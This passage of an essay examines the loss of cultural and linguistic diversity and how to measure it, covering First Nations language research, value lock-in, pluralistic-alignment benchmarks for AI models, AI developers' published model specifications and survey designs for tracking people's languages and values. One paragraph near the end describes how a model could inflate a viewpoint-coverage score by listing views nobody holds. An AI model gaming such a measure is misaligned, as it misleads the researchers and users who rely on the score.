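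The community health argument rests mainly on research among First Nations in British Columbia, Canada. In 1998, Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde reported in *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* that youth suicide rates varied enormously among the province's 196 bands, or First Nations communities. Rates were much lower in bands that had taken steps to preserve their culture and control their own affairs. Health Research BC's *Aboriginal youth suicide and cultural continuity* adds that 90% of the youth suicides occurred in fewer than 10% of the bands.

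In 2007, Darcy Hallett joined Chandler and Lalonde to test whether language mattered too. They grouped bands by whether at least half the members reported being able to converse in an Aboriginal language. The annual youth suicide rate was about 13 per 100,000 in bands where at least half did and 97 in the others. Language knowledge still helped predict the rate after they accounted for six other markers of cultural continuity, such as self-government and control of schools.

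The difference is striking, but only a few bands had such widespread knowledge of their language. Among 1,500 young people, a rate of 13 per 100,000 means about one death in five years, so a single additional death could double the rate. The study also compares whole communities at roughly one point in time. It doesn't show whether the young people who spoke the language were the ones at lower risk, or whether teaching it would save lives. Bands that kept their language may have lost less land or had fewer children sent to residential schools, and healthier communities may find it easier to run language classes.

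The result is a good reason to support communities that want language programmes and to follow young people's health before and after the programmes begin. It is weak evidence that language loss by itself causes suicide, and it provides little evidence about groups that shifted to another language without such a history of dispossession.

### Locked-in values and a world culture

A loss of diversity could also matter because it leaves future people with fewer ideas to draw on. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warns of *value lock-in*, in which one set of values prevails for an extremely long time. Whoever controlled advanced AI could use it to enforce their values indefinitely. Every past society has held moral views that later generations found terrible, so ours probably does too. MacAskill therefore wants different societies to experiment and learn from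 one another, without the world committing to one set of values.

People who agree today can change their minds later, so convergence alone is not lock-in. Keeping options open also requires some agreement, because societies can't keep trying different values if one is allowed to conquer the rest or silence its critics. MacAskill acknowledges that this is a paradox, since the world might have to make a few rules permanent, such as protections for free debate, to prevent other values from becoming permanent.

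The economist Robin Hanson has a different worry, which he calls *cultural drift*. A few centuries ago, the world had many small peasant cultures. War, famine and disease destroyed some whose norms served them badly, and others copied their more successful neighbours. Hanson argues that trade, travel and mass media have since merged most of these into a few large cultures, while prosperity lets even harmful norms persist. Norms still change, but little now removes bad changes. Competition between companies doesn't solve this, because companies in one culture share its basic norms. Hanson's main example is falling birth rates, which have spread to most of the world.

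National values mostly diverged over forty years in the World Values Survey, which is evidence against the idea that a single world culture already exists. The fall in birth rates across very different countries fits Hanson's account better, though people may also have fewer children because they have better contraception and more options. A deeper problem is that selection between cultures favors whatever helps a culture survive and spread, whether or not it is good, and slaveholding empires did both for thousands of years.

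The end of legal slavery is a clear case in which a loss of diversity was progress. Suppose half the world's countries allowed slavery and half banned it. The diversity index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen countries have different laws, would be about 50%. It would fall to zero whether every country banned slavery or every country allowed it.

Yet abolition also supports MacAskill's case for keeping dissent alive. Quakers and other small groups opposed slavery when most people accepted it, and a society that had silenced them might have kept slavery much longer. Disagreement helped people see that slavery was wrong, but once they saw this, they had no reason to preserve the pro-slavery view for the sake of variety.

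### Distinctions a measurement must respect

An index that records only how far diversity has fallen can't distinguish the end of Damin from the end of slavery. Researchers should report it with information about how the loss happened, whether people can undo it, and what they lost.

A loss can be partly chosen and partly imposed. Researchers can ask parents which language they would use if schools and clinics served both equally well, and check whether language shift slows when services improve. They also need to ask people in different positions. Abolition, for example, was imposed on slaveholders but gave enslaved people choices they had never had. Hale accepts that Damin could have disappeared anyway if the Lardil had lost interest, and writes that this "would have been their business", but the mission took that decision away from them.

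How easily a language's decline can be reversed depends on the ages of its speakers and the quality of its records. Parents who still speak a language can start using it with their children. If only great-grandparents speak it, the community has a few years to learn from them. Krauss notes that good records can make revival possible even after the last speaker dies, as with Hebrew. But Hale thinks a revived Damin would be a new tradition, because nobody remembers the life that surrounded the old one. Two languages with equally steep declines can therefore differ greatly in urgency.

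Whether a practice is harmful is a moral judgement that can't be calculated with a diversity formula. Kymlicka generally supports protecting a minority from outside pressure, but generally opposes letting it restrict its own members' freedom. Researchers should therefore ask a community's least powerful members, as well as its leaders, whether they want a practice to continue.

Researchers should also record practices separately from the language that accompanies them. Davis quotes a critic who points out that some languages have polite forms that reinforce caste distinctions. Speakers could drop those forms and keep the rest of the language. On Mornington Island, the mission's ban on initiation also ended the teaching of Damin, which most of the people responsible for the ban didn't know existed.

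## Do goals of value pluralism need their own measurements?

*Pluralistic alignment* is the aim of making AI represent or adapt to many value systems instead of one. Researchers have built tests for it, and AI companies have included related aims in the documents that describe how their models should behave. The tests measure what a model writes. They can't show whether its users are becoming more alike, because that also depends on what people ask for, accept and ignore.

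### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Imagine a town where 60% of people think a frail parent should move in with the children, 30% prefer a care home and 10% think the parent should stay put with paid help. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways a chatbot could reflect such disagreement:

- **Overton pluralism:** it presents every reasonable answer, so everyone who asks hears about all three options. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
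- **Steerable pluralism:** it faithfully reflects a perspective that someone specifies, so a user who puts family duty first gets advice that does the same.
- **Distributional pluralism:** it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so about 60 of every 100 people who ask hear that the parent should move in.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge problems with each goal. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless list can make a fringe view look as well supported as the others. Someone also has to decide which perspectives users may choose, and broad ones such as "Muslim" or "rural" encourage stereotypes. A model that matches a population will repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and it is unclear which population a product such as ChatGPT should match.

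Matching a population's mix of answers suits a program that simulates a survey better than one that gives advice. In the imaginary town, a chatbot that knew nothing about its users and gave each answer as often as residents favour it would give 46% of users the answer they favour. A chatbot that always recommended moving in would do so for 60%.

### How models score

The best test of Overton pluralism so far relies on people's judgement of whether an answer represents them. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 people in the United States and used 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and family. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements and rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well each represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to group participants by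 viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the model's answer at least 4 on average.

On average, the models covered 35% to 41% of the viewpoints on a question. Even the best answers from all eight models together covered only 69%. A view counted as not covered if an answer left it out or mentioned it too briefly. The participants all lived in one country. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works on pluralism and related subjects and found none that met their criteria for testing Overton pluralism by country or subgroup.

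A model can seem neutral without covering many views, for example by giving one bland centrist answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage tended to strike people as more politically slanted. The correlation was −0.41, but it comes from only seven models and could easily be due to chance.

A model can also present a narrower range of views when it has information about the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the claims people make in open discussions, and reports that the answers cover fewer of those claims once a user reveals what they believe. If users share more about themselves over time, they could hear fewer opposing views as a result.

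Tests of steerable pluralism give mixed results. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave six models profiles of invented users, which combined values taken from World Values Survey answers with preferences about style. The models had to pick which of two answers the user would prefer. With a full profile of about 200 statements on values, plus the style preferences, the best models were right less than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only the relevant statements, they were right more than 99% of the time. Models therefore seem to have trouble finding what matters in a long profile. However, the 99% is partly a result of how the test was built, because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 had chosen correctly when given just the relevant statements. When a user's values and preferred style pointed to different answers, the models tended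 to follow the style.

Steering towards real communities is harder to judge because members disagree about their own norms. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on the norms of contrasting Reddit communities. The best model scored about 65%, while human experts scored 81%.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) compares how far instructions can shift the values in different models' answers. The values shifted a lot in Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5 but only a little in Claude-4 and Phi-4. A large shift isn't necessarily a success. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model may respond strongly to a label such as a nationality or a religion by exaggerating that group's views. They recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ, to check whether the model's answers differ anyway.

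For distributional pluralism, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on predicting how groups of people would answer questions from 20 datasets. A score of 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular, and 100 is a perfect match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree but worsened them on questions where people are divided, which matter most for pluralism.

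Most of these scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

A model can also match each country fairly well and still lose the differences between countries. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) had four openly available models simulate survey respondents from up to six countries. They expressed the differences between the simulated countries as a percentage of the differences between the real ones. Giving each simulated person a detailed profile usually matched individual countries best, but it preserved only 14% to 59% of the real differences. Telling the model only where the respondent lived exaggerated the differences to between 184% and 501% of their real size.

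This can happen because the models' errors are much larger than the differences between countries. On the value questions, Chae and colleagues calculated that giving all the real countries identical answers would introduce an error only 9.3% as large as the models' typical error. An ordinary accuracy score would therefore barely change if every national difference disappeared. The flattening may be partly due to the method, since the detailed profiles took no account of which country a person came from.

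### A perfect score and a uniform population

Suppose ten writing styles are equally common and a chatbot can write in any of them on request. It would get full marks on a test of steerability. But suppose one style is the default, and 80% of people never change it, while the other 20% choose the style they prefer. The default's share of what people write rises from 0.10 to 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.82, and the share of each other style falls to 0.02. The effective number of styles at q = 2 drops from 10 to 1/(0.82² + 9 × 0.02²) = 1.48.

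The company could try to fix this by giving each user a default style picked at random from the ten. Its chatbot would then reproduce the original mix of styles and also pass a test of distributional pluralism. Whether that solves the problem depends on who used the styles before. Suppose each belonged to a different region, and all ten regions were the same size.

| | Before AI | One default for everyone | A random default for each user |
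|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of styles in the whole country | 10 | 1.48 | 10 |
| Cultural distance between the regions | 1 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

With random defaults, the country as a whole remains as varied as before, but the regions become almost identical. In each region, 28% of people write in the local style and 8% in each of the other nine. A default that followed each region's style would avoid this, though some people would resent a chatbot that guessed how they talk from where they live.

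The 80% figure is invented, but developers could easily calculate the real one for their own products, and publishing it would be useful. Conversely, a model that fails every test of pluralism will have little effect on a population that mostly ignores its advice.

### What developers and UNESCO have promised

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to understand people's intentions and values in situations that instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists human agency as one of the five values, defined as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Models should also follow relevant social norms and use context, including memories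 of earlier conversations, to infer a person's preferences.

OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style. Models might then adapt more to each user, or they might default to whatever style training produces. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

*Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how models should behave. They largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. The survey did not follow respondents to see how using a model affected them.

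Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes two ways to guide a model, clear rules and good judgement, and explains the advantages of each. Anthropic also wants Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) notes that specific groups of people write such documents, so a model trained on one may reflect its writers' culture.

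All of these commitments concern how a model behaves or whom the company consults, so a company could keep every one of them without finding out whether its users were growing more alike. It would also struggle to find out alone, because it sees what people do with its own product but not what they write by hand, what language they speak at home or how people who never use AI are changing.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, comes closer to asking about people. Its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI encourages governments to examine how translation programs and voice assistants affect language, including the risk that endangered languages and dialects disappear because people use them less. The recommendation isn't binding, and this passage leaves the method to each government. Governments could extend to AI an older UNESCO framework, from 2003, which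 assesses the vitality of languages by nine factors, including transmission between generations and use in new media.

On October 15, 2026, UNESCO held a session on AI and living heritage in East and South-East Asia. AIthropology Lab reports that UNESCO asked in its announcement whether AI applications had contributed to revitalization and how knowledge holders had taken part in designing them. Researchers cannot answer either question by testing a model. AIthropology Lab objects that the questions assume an application already exists.

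### Measuring people as well as models

For some purposes, government censuses and the World Values Survey, which already asks about convictions, are enough without a new programme. A good census will eventually show whether fewer children speak a language, for example. But a census seldom records who uses AI or for what, and the ten years between censuses is a long time for a language that only some parents pass on. Existing surveys can also give conflicting results about whether a language is growing, as they did in Wales. The cheapest improvement would be to add a few questions about AI to existing surveys and keep the wording the same from then on.

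A comparison also needs a baseline from before people used AI. It is too late to collect new baseline data for English, but archives hold dated school essays, letters and forum posts from before November 2022. AI still works poorly in most small languages, so researchers can record how people speak and write them without its help. Researchers need baseline data from at least two dates to tell a new trend from one that was already under way.

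Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, offer a useful way to compare a range of writing with a baseline. They measured how many passages of human-written Harry Potter fan fiction had a close match among passages by a language model. Five small models matched 46.7% on average. A second human-written sample of the same size matched 88.5%, so even human writers don't cover everything that other humans write. The gap between the models and the human sample was largest for the most unusual passages.

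The same method would work with recent human writing in place of the model's. Researchers could measure how much of the range of 2021 school essays a set from 2026 covers, then do the same with a second set from 2021 for comparison. If the 2026 essays match 70% of the originals and the second 2021 set matches 88%, some of the range has been lost. A change in the curriculum could also explain the gap, so all the essays should answer the same question.

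Researchers need some samples that people certainly produced without AI, such as supervised handwriting, exam scripts and recorded conversations. Detection programs are a poor substitute, because a person may have rewritten an AI draft or picked up AI phrases from colleagues. Researchers also need ordinary text, whether or not AI helped write it, because that is what other people read. If ordinary text grows more uniform while unaided language stays as varied as before, people have kept their own habits and the effect ends when they stop using AI.

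The best way to study values and language habits is with a *panel*, in which researchers interview the same people repeatedly. Suppose they compare 1,000 heavy AI users with 1,000 non-users, now and again in three years, on a statement that half of each group agrees with. If they interview new people each time, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups' changes is about 6 percentage points. If they interview the same people, and the answers at the two dates correlate at 0.7, it is about 3.4 points. A real effect of 5 points would be hard to detect with new people and fairly clear with a panel.

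The weakness of panels is that people drop out. Young adults who leave a village for the city are the hardest to find again and the most likely to have switched languages.

Researchers should report diversity within groups separately from differences between them, as the ten regions illustrate. Chae and colleagues' index works for real populations as well as simulated ones. It would express today's differences between groups as a percentage of the baseline differences. It measures only the size of the differences, so two groups could swap opinions without changing it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are 80% and 20% in favour, and a model that reverses their opinions still matches the overall average of 50%. A national average could hide a similar reversal among people. A report should therefore show which groups moved and in what direction, and how many interviews each figure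 is based on.

Simulating respondents would be far cheaper than interviewing people, but it can't replace interviews here. A monitoring programme that relied on simulations could report that countries' values had converged when they hadn't, because the model had understated the differences between them.

For a small language, the most informative question is which language parents speak to children under five and which language the children answer in. When children understand the older language but reply in the national one, that is an early warning that a census question about the parents would miss. Interviewers should ask about settings such as the clinic, the playground and the chatbot, because people usually stop using a language in some settings before the number of speakers falls.

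| What to measure | Data | Index | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Supervised writing and old exam scripts | Variation within groups; Jensen–Shannon divergence between them | People write differently in a test |
| Range of ideas | Answers to the same open question, before and after | Share of old answers that new ones match, relative to a second old sample | Depends on how a program judges similarity |
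| Values | Panel interviews | Greenberg's index within groups; cultural distance between them | The same words can change meaning |
| Language use | Diaries, and observers in public places | Share of conversations in each language, by setting | Misses much of what people say in private |
| Transmission | Repeated interviews with parents of young children | Share of children who hear the language and share who reply in it; EGIDS level | Depends on parents' own reports |
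| Practices and knowledge | Demonstrations and interviews that the community agrees to | Number of people able to do each thing, by age | Hard to compare between places |
| AI use | Records that people volunteer | Share of writing and advice that passes through AI, by language | Volunteers may not be typical |

Once an index brings rewards, people will find ways to raise it without increasing diversity. A model can improve its coverage of viewpoints by listing many, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with *validity*, the share of the model's viewpoints that people actually support. If people hold four views and a model lists ten, including all four, its coverage is 100% but its validity is 40%. A developer could also add random quirks to a chatbot's prose to make it look varied, and a government could raise its count of a language's speakers by including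 more beginners.

These tricks are harder if the measuring organization is independent of the companies or ministries it reports on and changes some of its questions each time. It would also help to treat a sharp fall in an index as a reason for closer study, without attaching automatic fines or bonuses to the index. Developers could then ignore the results more easily, which is a real drawback, but probably a smaller one than having a number that everyone has learned to manipulate.

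### Attributing a change to AI

Researchers can compare communities because AI systems begin to support languages at different times, and schools and offices adopt these systems at different times. Suppose chatbots begin to work well in one small language in 2027 and in a similar one in 2030. Between 2026 and 2029, the share of parents who speak the language to their young children falls from 60% to 54% in the first community and from 58% to 49% in the second. The share fell by 6 percentage points in the first and 9 in the second, so good AI support may have prevented a loss of 3 points.

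That conclusion holds only if the two languages would otherwise have declined at the same rate. Researchers can check whether their rates of decline matched before 2026. They can also look at a group that AI should hardly affect, such as people over 80 who don't use it. If this group's habits diverged just as much between the two communities, something other than AI was probably responsible. Because developers tend to start with languages that have active supporters, the fairest comparison is with the languages they would support next.

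AI may also change people who don't use it, so a comparison of users with non-users in one town could miss much of the effect. Comparing whole towns or districts reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent observations. Ten districts with 5,000 people each provide closer to ten observations than 50,000, because people in the same district share schools, employers and local news.

A lottery would give stronger evidence. If an education ministry can afford AI tutors for only a fifth of its schools each year, it could draw lots to decide which schools get them first. Some schools could get a tutor that teaches in the local language and others one that teaches in the national language. The children waiting for a tutor would wait no longer than under any other plan.

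These opportunities won't last, because fewer places will be without AI as it spreads. Researchers will then have to compare heavy users with light users, who differ in many other ways. A ministry that plans to evaluate its AI tutors therefore needs to collect baseline data before any school starts using them.

### Who holds the data and chooses the categories

A list of families who speak a minority language, with notes on what they ask a chatbot, would help a government that wanted to persecute them. Removing names offers little protection when all the speakers live in one village. This is the strongest objection to monitoring, and good design only partly resolves it.

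People should take part by choice and be able to withdraw. A program on the participant's own phone could add up the minutes spent in each language and send only the totals, so that no researcher sees a conversation. A community organization could hold the records, and researchers could withhold results about very small groups. Where the state is hostile, it may be better not to collect the data at all, although monitoring would then provide the least information about some of the languages under the most pressure.

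Outside experts may also choose categories that miss what a community cares about. Rios-Sialer argues that the people affected should decide which differences count and how to score them. The paper illustrates this with an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse a man, same-sex couples became more common, and the model sometimes changed the plot so that the nurse turned out to be a woman. A study of vocabulary or regional style could easily have missed this pattern.

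A monitoring programme could ask a short set of common questions everywhere and let each community add its own. Results from the local questions wouldn't be comparable between places, but they might matter more to the people who answer them. For example, a fishing village might want to know something an international survey is unlikely to include, such as how many teenagers can predict the weather by watching the sea.

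Measurement can also discourage change in what it records. UNESCO's announcement acknowledges this risk for living practices. The linguist Aguilar Gil argues that a language should not be classed with dance and music as an artistic expression. People also argue, think and dream in their language, and it changes as they use it. If a baseline from 2026 became the official standard, teachers might correct children for speaking differently from their grandparents, and an index would count every new expression as damage.

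To avoid this, researchers should treat the baseline as a description of one moment. They should add new words, styles and languages to their categories as they appear, and ask people whether they welcome the change. Interviews also take time from the people who know a language best, and a village with one trained language teacher would probably gain more if that teacher spent the time teaching another class instead of answering another survey.
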